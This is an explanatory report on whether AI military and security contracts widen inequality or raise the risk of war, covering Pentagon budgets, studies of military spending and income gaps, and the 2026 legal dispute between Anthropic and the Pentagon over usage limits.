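# Whether AI-driven military and security deals are likely to increase inequality and the risk of violent conflict

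## The deals and the two claims made about them

Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) for their armies, intelligence services, police forces and border guards, and sell it to one another. The US military has worked on AI since at least 2014, at first mainly for drones and other robots, and it now also buys the large language models behind commercial chatbots. An AI-driven deal is a contract, sale or agreement between states under which an army, police force or intelligence service obtains AI or equipment that depends on it. Critics say these deals concentrate wealth and power and make war more likely. Defenders say they deter attack, save lives and can help weaker states protect themselves.

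### What governments buy

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts for general AI models, worth up to $200 million each, with four American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The AI tools now used on the Pentagon's classified networks came from those prototypes.

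Decision-support systems have a narrower role. They sort data and recommend targets or actions, and a person formally decides. DefenseScoop's *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026) reports a $192 million award to the software company Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril for TITAN, a targeting system. The US Army expects eight units within 18 months. Palantir has a much larger contract for its Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data for commanders. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), that contract began at $480 million in May 2024, and the Pentagon raised its ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. For fiscal year 2027 alone, the Pentagon wants more than $1.5 billion to widen access to the system.

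An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is switched on. An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is one itself, and people still steer most of them. US budget papers group the two together. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Those sums also cover logistics, defences against enemy drones and a refuelling aircraft, so they overstate the price of autonomous weapons by an unknown amount. Much of the increase would go to one little-known office, DAWG, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

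All of this is a request, not yet a deal. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress, notes that the Pentagon asked for money for drones and AI as mandatory funding, which falls outside the yearly spending bills.

Prices for surveillance and policing software are harder to establish. Fortune (2024) put AI projects at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which runs US border and immigration enforcement, at about $700 million over two years. That figure is old, and it is a poor guide to policing because the two largest Pentagon contracts, worth $208 million together, were both for the Army. Military and police purchases are also hard to separate. *When algorithms go to war* (2026), a report by the peace organisation PAX and the privacy group Privacy International, points out that the same technologies are used for surveillance in war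 and at home.

The last kind of deal covers exports and agreements between states. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) cites the cloud computing contracts that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government and military, but does not give their price. Sales of armed drones to African governments are another example. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook (SIPRI, 2026) reports that the volume of major arms moving between countries rose 9.2% from 2016–20 to 2021–25, to its highest level since the cold war. It is unclear how much of that trade depends on AI, because the measure tracks weapons and not the software inside them.

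### How much money

SIPRI estimates that world military spending was $2.9 trillion in 2025, a third of it by the United States, but it breaks that total down by country and region, not by technology. *Defense Dividends* (Phenomenal World, 2026) cites an industry estimate that worldwide sales of military AI were $22 billion in 2025.

The largest recent figure for one country is the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027, which the trade publication MeriTalk gives as $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal". This is the best available total for military AI, but it has serious limits. It includes command networks that are only partly AI, and it covers more than one year's spending because the arsenal is a multi-year project. It also excludes separate drone funding and every other country. The labels change from year to year, so the figure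 can't be used to show a trend. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy", and CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) shows that $9.4 billion of it, or 70%, was for aerial drones.

Signed contracts are better evidence than requests. Critics, including Phenomenal World, often repeat that the value of US federal AI contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2023. The figures come from *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The study counted federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. The $4.6 billion is the potential value of those contracts, the most the government could end up paying. The money it had committed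 (obligated funds) rose from $261 million to $675 million.

Most of the jump came from contracts that had no funds committed yet. Larson and colleagues counted 226 new contracts with a maximum of $15 million each and 25 with a maximum of $30 million each. These maximums add up to $4.1 billion of the $4.6 billion. The comparison also sets one year of new contracts against the previous five years.

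Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, brought the series up to March 2026:

| Contracts in the count | Funds committed | Potential value |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, to 2022 | $261 million | $355 million |
| Second batch, to 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion |

The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value in the last row. Committed funds grew more than tenfold between the second batch and the third, but the third covers about two and a half years, while the second covers either 12 months or about 20, depending on which of the two Brookings articles is used for its dates. Committed funds per year grew roughly four- to sevenfold.

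That is still fast, but another count shows much slower growth. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), by market analysts who advise government contractors, reports $5.6 billion in federal AI commitments over the three years, with growth of 6%. The two counts cover overlapping periods, but one total is several times the other. Searching for the words "artificial intelligence" misses AI in contracts that do not mention it, and will show a boom when officials merely start using the label more. Neither count can include secret programmes. It seems fair to conclude that the US military commits at least a few billion dollars a year under contracts that name AI, and has asked for tens of billions.

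### The claims

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia put both charges into one sentence: competition over AI weapons risks more death and devastation, and also greater inequality of power and wealth. The two need different evidence, so it helps to pull them apart. Stated exactly, they are:

- **The inequality claim:** AI-driven deals are likely to make inequality greater than it would be without them.
- **The conflict claim:** AI-driven deals are likely to make violent conflict more frequent or more destructive than it would be without them.

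"Likely" means more probable than not. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

PAX and Privacy International lean towards both claims. They see a dangerous concentration of power in a few firms with close ties to government, and they warn that decision-support systems shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. In *The Business of Military AI*, Ayoub (2026) sees a danger to civil liberties and lives in military AI without oversight. An essay in Phenomenal World argues that finance could make war more likely, because investors now hold large stakes in arms makers in the United States, Europe and China at once, and their returns are hard to reconcile with a stable peace. The holdings are well documented, but the claim that they raise the risk of war is an inference from investors' incentives, and the essay does not trace any particular conflict to them.

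The Pentagon defends its spending as deterrence, presenting its 2027 budget under the slogan "Peace Through Strength". It says the drone money is partly to protect American troops from enemy drones. Larson and colleagues also think governments could use AI to increase both security and freedom, but they warn that this could harm privacy and openness.

This argument involves three kinds of inequality. Economic inequality is the difference in income and wealth between people. Political inequality is the difference in how much power rulers, companies and citizens have to decide what a state does. Inequality between states is the difference in their military and technological strength. A contract that makes a firm's shareholders rich increases economic inequality, but it increases political inequality only if the firm also gains a say in what the government does.

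Violent conflict here means war between states, civil war, or organised violence by a state against its own people. The distinction matters because a weapon that deters a foreign army may do nothing to prevent a massacre at home. SIPRI counted 49 states with armed conflict in 2025, and most of the fighting was internal. Conflicts between states rose from three to six. Some conflicts are hard to classify. SIPRI places the war in Gaza in a grey zone, for example, because one party is a state and the other aspires to be one.

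How often conflicts start is also separate from how many people they kill. About a third of the estimated 238,000 deaths in 2025 occurred in Ukraine. Initiation is the first use of force in a dispute, and escalation is an increase in a dispute's intensity or extent. A technology could make small clashes more common and large wars rarer, or the reverse.

One deal can move these measures in opposite directions. Suppose a poor country with a hostile neighbour buys a fleet of cheap armed drones. This reduces the military inequality between the two states and may deter the neighbour from invading. But the drones need few soldiers and work just as well against rebels or a rival faction, so they also give the president more power within the country and perhaps make civil war more likely. Whether the deal increased inequality or conflict therefore depends on which kind is meant.

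### The world without the deal

Both claims are comparisons with what would have happened without the deals. A rise in inequality or violence after a government bought AI is not enough to establish either one, since it might have happened anyway. According to SIPRI, armed conflict and political tension are the main reasons many states buy arms. Countries that expect to fight buy weapons, so finding that buyers fight more often than other countries would not show that the weapons caused the fighting.

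The right comparison is with what would happen without the deal. The buyer may find another seller, or a rival state may buy while this one abstains.

The harm a sale adds is *h* − *p* × *r*, where *h* is the harm the system does in the buyer's hands under this seller's terms, *r* is the harm a competitor's equivalent would do, and *p* is the chance that the buyer gets that equivalent if the seller refuses. As an invented example, if both versions would do 10 units of harm and the chance of a replacement is 90%, the sale adds 10 − 9 = 1 unit. If the first seller's restrictions would cut the harm from its version to 8, the sale adds 8 − 9 = −1, so refusing it would slightly increase the expected harm. The same reasoning reduces the benefits that defenders claim, because a seller cannot take full credit for deterrence that a competitor would have supplied.

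Past cases suggest that *p* is often high in the United States. Anthropic insisted on contract limits on mass surveillance of US citizens and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon rejected them. The Pentagon's technology chief told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 2026. Google withdrew from an earlier Maven contract in 2018 after its staff protested. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit the protests with slowing Google's return to military work, but Maven continued and grew.

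The argument that someone else will sell it still calls for caution. It is convenient for the seller, who rarely knows *p*. A replacement may also come late or work less well, and even a delay has some effect. *p* also depends on what other companies do. It is high when several will accept the buyer's terms, and would fall if most refused.

Governments face the same problem. A state may become less safe if its rival buys military AI and it does not, so each purchase can look defensive on its own. Yet together the purchases can leave every state in more danger than if none had bought. Whether one government should sign a contract is therefore a separate question from whether all governments should agree to limit such contracts, and evidence on one does not settle the other.

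### The technology and the deal

Some effects come from what the technology can do. A drone, for example, spares its operator the risk of death whether a state arsenal or a private company built it. Other effects depend on who sells the technology, on what terms, and under whose oversight. A government that wanted to keep the first kind of effect and avoid the second could buy the same technology from another seller, on other terms, or under different oversight.

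The terms of a deal can change what an AI system will do. General AI models often refuse requests that their makers consider harmful. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. The refusal rate is a contractual choice, and a police force or another ministry could ask for a high one from the same underlying model.

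How a government picks its supplier mostly affects who gets the money and the influence. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, describes a memo that orders agencies to find uses for Palantir's software but doesn't mention the justifications that the rules require for work without competition. However, Denford and colleagues found that open competition was by far the most frequent route to a federal AI contract, and that 87% of vendors held only one or two contracts. They call that a healthy sign, but they also found that large established firms dominate the total value, so the number of small suppliers is a poor guide to where the money goes.

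Oversight is the third part of a deal. The paperwork for the July 2025 contracts became public only after a lawsuit, and much of it was heavily redacted. If legislators and courts cannot see what an army has bought, the deal weakens their control over the army even if the technology is harmless.

### Reasoning from earlier technologies

Most of the contracts described above date from 2024 or later, so their effects are too recent to appear in statistics on income or war. The longer record covers mass conscript armies, armed drones, past arms races, and military equipment for police. This evidence is relevant to AI only where AI would have its effects through the same mechanism.

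Armed drones are an example of how evidence about one weapon could apply to AI. Drones let a government use force without risking a crew. If governments with drones used force more often for that reason, the finding would apply to AI, provided that AI lowers the risk to soldiers in the same way and by a similar amount. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence. If governments used drones more often because they were cheap, for example, the finding would apply to cheap weapons, and to AI only where AI is cheap.

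The comparison can fail when weapons differ in cost. Expensive weapons favour rich states and large firms, while cheap ones spread. AI does some of both, because a leading model is expensive to train but cheap to copy. The history of battleships may be a fair guide to a $46 billion AI arsenal but a bad one to small drones with simple guidance software, for which the history of the rifle might be more useful.

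Speed is another difference from past arms races, in which a country could often watch a rival's shipyard for years and respond. Software can change in weeks, out of sight, and the Pentagon's technology chief told Vincent that the lead among AI companies shifts every month. Evidence from slow build-ups may therefore understate the danger of surprise, but it may also overstate how long any advantage lasts, and so how tempting it is to exploit. Machines also act faster than people once a crisis has begun, so past crises in which leaders had days to think are weak evidence of how leaders would act with only minutes.

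The comparison can also mislead if the technologies replace different numbers of people. Tanks and remotely steered drones changed what soldiers did, but armies still needed crews, mechanics and analysts, any of whom could refuse an order. If AI takes over most of those jobs, the older cases will understate its effect on who holds power. A comparison can also overstate that effect. Mass conscription drew millions of ordinary men into armies and made rulers depend on them. Treating AI as the reverse of conscription assumes that it replaces soldiers, which has not happened yet. Most of the software now on sale helps existing staff work faster.

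## Military spending and gaps in income and wealth

The claim that AI contracts widen economic inequality currently rests on studies of military spending in general. Economists have been testing the link between military spending and inequality since the 1990s and still disagree about it. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the money goes to personnel or equipment.

### Why bigger military budgets might widen the gap

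A government that spends more on its army may spend less on the poor. Peltier's research review, *The Relationship between Military Spending & Inequality* (2025), describes this "crowding out" as perhaps the best-known argument linking military spending to inequality. Welfare payments, housing subsidies and food aid go mainly to people on low incomes, so cutting them to buy weapons increases inequality directly, while cuts to schools and clinics increase it more slowly.

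Governments cut social spending to pay for arms less often than critics suggest. In *Military Expenditures and Income Inequality*, Biscione and Caruso (2019) studied countries moving from communism to market economies between 1990 and 2015. Higher military spending went with lower subsidies in these countries, but had no significant effect on health or education budgets. In *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup?*, Marzian and Trebesch (2025) examined 150 years of data and found that governments paid for build-ups mostly by borrowing and raising taxes, and rarely by cutting other budgets. Their *Guns and Butter*, which covers 114 military booms in 20 countries from 1870 to 2022, also found little sign of a trade-off between arms and social spending.

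Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are more worried, and warn in the *World Economic Outlook* (2026) that military build-ups could squeeze social spending and even cause unrest. Their data cover up to 164 countries since 1946. Money shifted from other programmes was a major source of funding in a quarter of build-ups, according to an IMF (2026) presentation. The Indian news site Scroll.in reports that spending on welfare, health and education fell sharply in those cases. It also reports that about two thirds of build-ups relied on borrowing, and that public debt rose by about 7 percentage points within three years. In wartime, debt rose by 14 points, and governments cut social spending regardless of how they financed the war.

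Borrowing may only postpone the cuts, because interest payments take up part of later budgets. But whether an arms contract crowds out other spending depends on how the government pays for it.

Military orders can also raise the pay of people who already earn well. Defence companies need specialists who take years to train, so a surge in orders raises the pay of those who already have the skills. Ali (2007), in *Military Expenditures and Inequality*, used this argument to explain why pay gaps grow with military budgets. In an earlier report, Peltier found that some large American contractors paid between 20% and 160% more than the national average for the same occupation. A mechanical engineer at Lockheed Martin earned $125,000 in 2018, against $87,370 across all sectors. These are simple averages, so part of the gap may reflect experience or location. Lin and Ali (2009), in *Military Spending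 and Inequality*, add that the effect may fade as more workers move into the field. The effect is probably weak for AI specialists anyway, because most of the demand for them comes from commercial companies.

Arms contracts make money for shareholders, who tend to be wealthy. Abell (1994), in *Military Spending and Income Inequality*, argued that military contracts were more profitable than commercial production and that contractors offered fewer opportunities to women and minorities.

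### Why they might narrow it

The opposite argument is that military spending narrows these gaps, partly by creating jobs. When unemployment is high, military orders and recruitment put people to work, and people on low incomes gain most from a job. The armed forces also take recruits with little education, pay them steadily and train them. Some military technology later becomes useful to everyone. Peltier's examples include canned food and the mobile phone, which spared poor countries the cost of landline networks.

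Recruits who get training from the military also risk injury, which income statistics don't measure. Peltier cites Kriner and Shen, who found that among American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, non-fatal injury rates were 50% higher for the poorest three tenths of the income scale than for the rest. Recruits from poorer backgrounds also tend to get army jobs that lead to lower-paid civilian work.

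The argument that military spending produces useful civilian technology is weaker for AI than it was for the mobile phone. The Pentagon's contracts of July 2025 were for models that companies had already built for commercial customers, so in this case the technology moved from civilian to military use. Military money did not create the chatbot, though it may still speed up some research with civilian uses.

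### What the studies found

Peltier concludes that most of the evidence points to wider inequality, with "by far, many more studies" supporting this view than the opposite one. The margin is smaller than that wording suggests. The review's tables list thirteen studies, but only eight estimate the effect of military spending on gaps in income or pay. The estimated effect is to widen the gaps in five of those studies and narrow them in two, while in one it depends on the type of spending. The five studies that don't estimate this effect are about economic growth, gender inequality, police equipment or the aftermath of war.

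Ali's study is one of the five. Peltier places it in the Cold War, although its data run from 1987 to 1997 and so come mostly from the years after. The working paper behind it, Ali and Galbraith (2003), in *Military Expenditures and Inequality*, used data on 160 countries and measured inequality with the Theil index:

T = Σ (*yᵢ*/*y*) × log[(*yᵢ*/*y*) / (*Nᵢ*/*N*)]

Here *yᵢ*/*y* is one industry's share of all pay and *Nᵢ*/*N* is its share of all workers. The index is zero if average pay is the same in every industry, and it rises as the gaps in average pay between industries widen.

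Ali and Galbraith found that higher military spending per person raised the inequality index. Their estimates imply that an extra $100 per person would add 0.01 to 0.03 to the index, which averaged 0.08, so the effect they call small is small only per dollar.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Military spending had no significant effect in a simple regression. A significant effect appeared only after Ali and Galbraith corrected for the possibility that inequality affects military budgets. The correction assumes that factors such as arms imports influence pay gaps only through military spending, which is hard to verify. The index also covers only manufacturing pay, as Lin and Ali point out, so it leaves out profits, welfare payments and soldiers' wages. At best, the study supports the argument about skilled workers' pay.

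Ali also found that inequality increases military spending. The reasoning is that unequal societies have more unrest, and their rulers pay for force to contain it. If so, this effect accounts for some of the correlation between military spending and inequality. But in the working paper, the effect weakened when Ali and Galbraith accounted for arms trading, and it lost statistical significance when they added population. *Military Expenditures and Inequality in the Middle East and North Africa* (Ali, 2012) found that more unequal countries in that region spent less on their militaries.

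Abell's study of the United States from 1972 to 1991 found that income inequality rose with military spending, even after allowing for taxes, growth, interest rates, inflation and other government spending. Two decades in one country is a small sample for so many controls. Lin and Ali also note that Abell assumed inequality had no effect on the military budget. Biscione and Caruso, who had more data, used three measures of military spending and three of inequality, and found a positive relationship throughout.

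By contrast, Chletsos and Roupakias found that military spending narrowed income gaps in 14 NATO countries from 1977 to 2007, though they had expected it to widen them. They found no significant effect of inequality on military spending. Peltier notes that the results change with the variables used. Udimal and co-authors studied the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) from 1990 to 2017 and also found that inequality fell as military spending rose. They attribute this to domestic production that employed many low-skilled workers.

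Studies outside Peltier's tables make the evidence more evenly divided. Using data on 58 countries from 1987 to 1999, Lin and Ali found that past military spending did not help predict later changes in inequality, and that inequality did not help predict military spending. They warn that earlier studies may have mistaken shared trends for a real connection. Thirteen years is a short time to detect a slow effect, so their result does not rule one out. Ali's study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1987 to 2005 found that military spending strongly reduced inequality. Ali has therefore published evidence that military spending increases inequality, that it reduces inequality and that it has no effect.

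Results for Europe are also mixed. Caruso and Biscione (2022), in *Militarization and Income Inequality in European Countries (2000-2017)*, found more inequality in more militarised countries. Dimitraki and Emmanouilidis (2025), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of Militarization and Income Inequality Nexus in Post-Socialist Eastern Europe*, found that militarisation up to a certain level slightly reduced inequality in 15 countries. They conclude that militarisation beyond that level increases inequality, but their estimate of this increase is not statistically significant.

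Two studies used nearly the same method to examine what happens after news that military spending will rise, but reached opposite conclusions about income inequality. *The Offensive Power of Defense News in Europe* (Ben Zeev, Pappa and Scola Gagliardi, 2025) covered 17 European economies over five decades and found that output, jobs and income inequality all rose. *Who benefits from increases in military spending?* (Beirne, Mumtaz and colleagues, 2025) covered 83 countries and found that military spending was about 4% higher five years after the news. Over the same period, average income rose by about 6% in the poorest tenth of the population and by 1.6% in the richest tenth.

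Those gains look too large for military spending to have caused. In a country that spends 3% of its income on defence, a 4% increase in that spending equals about 0.1% of national income. The richest tenth usually receives a third or more of all income, so a 1.6% gain for that group would equal at least 0.5%. The method may be capturing the effect of good economic news that arrived at the same time, a concern Beirne and colleagues raise themselves.

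The evidence is too mixed to conclude that larger military budgets usually widen income gaps. Results vary with the country, the period and the measure used.

### People or machines

Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating different kinds of military spending as one total. Spending on soldiers affects incomes differently from spending on aircraft and software. For example, a hypothetical $10 million could pay 200 recruits $50,000 each, or 40 engineers $150,000 each with $4 million left for computers and profit. The recruits come mostly from the lower half of the income scale, while the engineers are near the top. Economists call the first kind of spending labour-intensive and the second capital-intensive.

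Studies that separate the two support the distinction fairly well. Peltier describes work by Kentor, Jorgenson and Kick, who used military spending per soldier to measure how capital-intensive an army was. Across 82 countries from 1970 to 2000, income gaps were wider where armies spent more per soldier. High-tech armies need fewer people and pay them better, which removes a traditional way out of poverty. Ali and Galbraith found that, for a given level of spending, pay gaps were narrower in countries with larger armed forces.

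The results are less consistent for individual types of spending. In an undergraduate thesis on the United States from 1980 to 2010, Gledhill found that both buying and maintaining equipment increased inequality, but found only mixed evidence that soldiers' pay reduced it. In *Defence Spending and Income Inequality*, Tsitouras and Tsounis (2025) found that in Greece, spending on personnel reduced inequality the most in the long run, while spending on equipment reduced it by less. They also found that total military spending raised the income share of the wealthiest in the medium term.

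Military AI is mostly capital-intensive. Peltier lists it among the technologies that need a highly trained workforce and offer little to low-skilled workers. Software licences create few jobs beyond writing and supporting the software, and the data centres it runs on are expensive to build but need few staff. Small drones are a partial exception because factories have to make them in large numbers.

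The effect on inequality, though, depends on what the government would have bought instead of AI. If a targeting system replaces part of an order for fighter jets, the income gap barely changes, because both purchases are capital-intensive. If AI lets an army recruit fewer soldiers, the gap should widen. Imports also matter, because a country that buys military AI from abroad pays for it out of its own budget while the jobs and profits go to the seller's country.

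### How large the effect can be

Even if every dollar spent on military AI increased inequality, the direct effect would be small, because this spending is small compared with a national economy. US national income is about $30 trillion a year.

| Spending | Amount per year | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Funds committed under US federal AI contracts, average since September 2023 | about $2.9 billion | 0.01% |
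| Pentagon request for AI and joint command and control, fiscal 2027 | $58.5 billion | 0.2% |
| All US military spending | about $970 billion | 3% |

The $58.5 billion is a high estimate of one year's AI spending. Phenomenal World cites worldwide sales of $22 billion for 2025, which is less than 1% of world military spending. If every country spent 3% of its income on defence, as the United States does, those sales would be about 0.02% of world income.

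If the whole $58.5 billion went to rich Americans and came entirely out of everyone else's income, the share of national income that goes to the rich would rise by 0.2 percentage points. Peltier cites Pew Research Center figures showing that the upper-income group's share of US household income rose from 29% to 48% between 1970 and 2018, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. The increase in this extreme case would equal about six months of that long-term trend.

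A realistic figure is lower still, since some of the money would have gone to rich people anyway. The change in the richest tenth's share of national income is roughly

*a* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

where *a* is the spending as a share of national income, *s*₁ is the part of it that the richest tenth receives, and *s*₀ is the part they would have received from whatever the money would otherwise have bought. Suppose they get 60% of the money spent on AI and 50% of the money spent on other weapons. If AI worth 0.2% of national income replaces other weapons, their share rises by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 points, which no survey could detect.

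Now suppose that a third of the whole defence budget, worth 1% of national income, moves from soldiers' pay to AI systems. If the richest tenth received only 10% of that pay, their share of national income would rise by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 percentage points, 25 times as much as when AI replaces other equipment. These percentages are invented, but with any plausible ones, national inequality would change little if AI replaced other equipment and could rise considerably if it replaced people.

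A small national effect can still be a serious loss for the people who bear it. If the poorest tenth receives 2% of national income and the government pays for its AI by cutting their benefits, a purchase worth 0.2% of national income costs them a tenth of their income. The poor may therefore be affected more by how the government funds the purchase than by what it buys.

### Who owns the companies

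The calculation covers a year's income, but wealth can change by much more because a share price reflects the profits investors expect for years to come. If a company wins a contract that adds $1 billion to its yearly profit, and investors value it at 30 times its profit, its owners become $30 billion richer on paper. They lose that wealth if the orders stop.

Venture capital funds own much of the newer part of the industry, which includes the drone and software makers Anduril, Skydio and Shield AI. Phenomenal World reports that venture capital deals in defence technology rose from $27 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2025, more than double the $22 billion in military AI sales in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable because defence technology covers more than AI, but investors are clearly paying for sales they expect in the future. Unlisted companies usually don't have to publish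 who owns them, which makes it hard to measure how concentrated these gains are.

Ownership of the older, listed arms makers is easier to trace. The value of asset managers' holdings in the global arms industry has nearly tripled over the past decade. BlackRock, one of the largest asset managers, holds roughly 6% to 7% of both Airbus and the German arms maker Rheinmetall, and is also a major shareholder in Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. However, asset managers invest other people's money, including ordinary workers' pension funds, so these stakes do not show who ends up richer.

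Most of the gains probably still go to the rich, because they own most assets. Peltier reports that in 2024 the bottom half of American households had 2.5% of the nation's income and the top 0.1% had 13.5%. These look like shares of wealth rather than income, since half the population could hardly live on 2.5% of all income.

Beirne and colleagues found that the richest tenth's share of all wealth rose in high-income countries after news of higher military spending. They found no clear effect in poorer countries, and across the full sample of 83 countries the increase was only about 0.1% after a year. The gains in high-income countries came with a rise in the value of business assets, which the study counts separately from company shares. This supports the view that military spending benefits wealthy business owners, but it does not confirm that the gains come through the stock market.

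## Power between AI companies and governments

AI contracts are too small to change national income gaps by much, but they can shift political power. Critics disagree about who gains it. Some argue that the deals give a few companies power over the state, since an army that can't work without a firm's software has to accept the firm's terms. Others argue that the deals give governments power over companies, since a government is a rich customer that also makes and enforces the law, and can punish a supplier that turns down a request.

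Both claims can be true of different companies at the same time, and a shift in either direction can harm citizens. If power moves from companies to a president, political inequality may fall as long as legislators and courts keep the president in check. If they don't, the shift concentrates power in fewer people.

### The Anthropic dispute

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best-documented test of both claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the uncontested facts. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The company's terms for the military allowed some uses that it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon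 gave Anthropic a top secret clearance while both bans were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract.

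Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from working with it. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The court pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential.

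Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under a power Congress had created in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage by adversaries. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

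The two sides were still talking on 4 March, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which can help find weaknesses in software.

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had issued two designations under separate laws, so the company had to fight in two courts. In California it won a temporary order in March and most of its case on 27 August. The judge found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that the designation broke the 2010 law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued only that it could not trust the company. The judge also said that the Pentagon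 may choose any supplier it likes.

The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government instead. In April it refused to suspend the second designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The courts' disagreement is partly about how far judges should defer to the government. At a hearing in May, two of the three Washington judges asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

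Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

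Anthropic's rivals signed deals with the Pentagon without waiting for the courts to rule. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by 1 May the Pentagon also had contracts for classified work with Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI.

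The Pentagon took longer to replace Claude than to sign the contracts. In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. A Korean account based on the BBC's reporting, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), adds that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems.

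It is less clear how well the replacements work. Michael told Vincent that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, maintains that the change did not disrupt operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men have an interest in playing down the difficulty. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) doubt that the Pentagon has found an adequate substitute, but the reports they link to about trouble removing Claude date from March, when the work had barely begun. It is safest to conclude that the switch took about seven months, at a cost the Pentagon has not published.

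### Who had the power

The dispute is strong evidence that the state has power over its AI suppliers. The Pentagon removed a company whose model it had relied on, and tried to punish it well beyond cancelling the Pentagon's own orders. A ban on all business between the company and military contractors would affect a large part of the American economy, including the cloud companies that sell access to Claude. The court in California found that no law authorised such a ban.

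The other companies had been moving toward military work for years before the punishment. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance a year later. The punishment may have frightened them into accepting the Pentagon's terms, but any company that wanted the business already had a reason to sign.

The government could exclude Anthropic, but it did not make the company change its terms. A company that can survive without military customers can still refuse a government's demands. Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, and it is uncertain whether that law would let the government force a company to supply a model on terms the company rejects.

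There is less evidence that Anthropic had power over the state, although the Pentagon in effect argued in court that it did. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) summarises the argument that the military could not rely on a firm that might "pull the plug at any time" because of its ideological views. The technical evidence in California contradicts this for models already in use, because Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and cannot see what users ask it.

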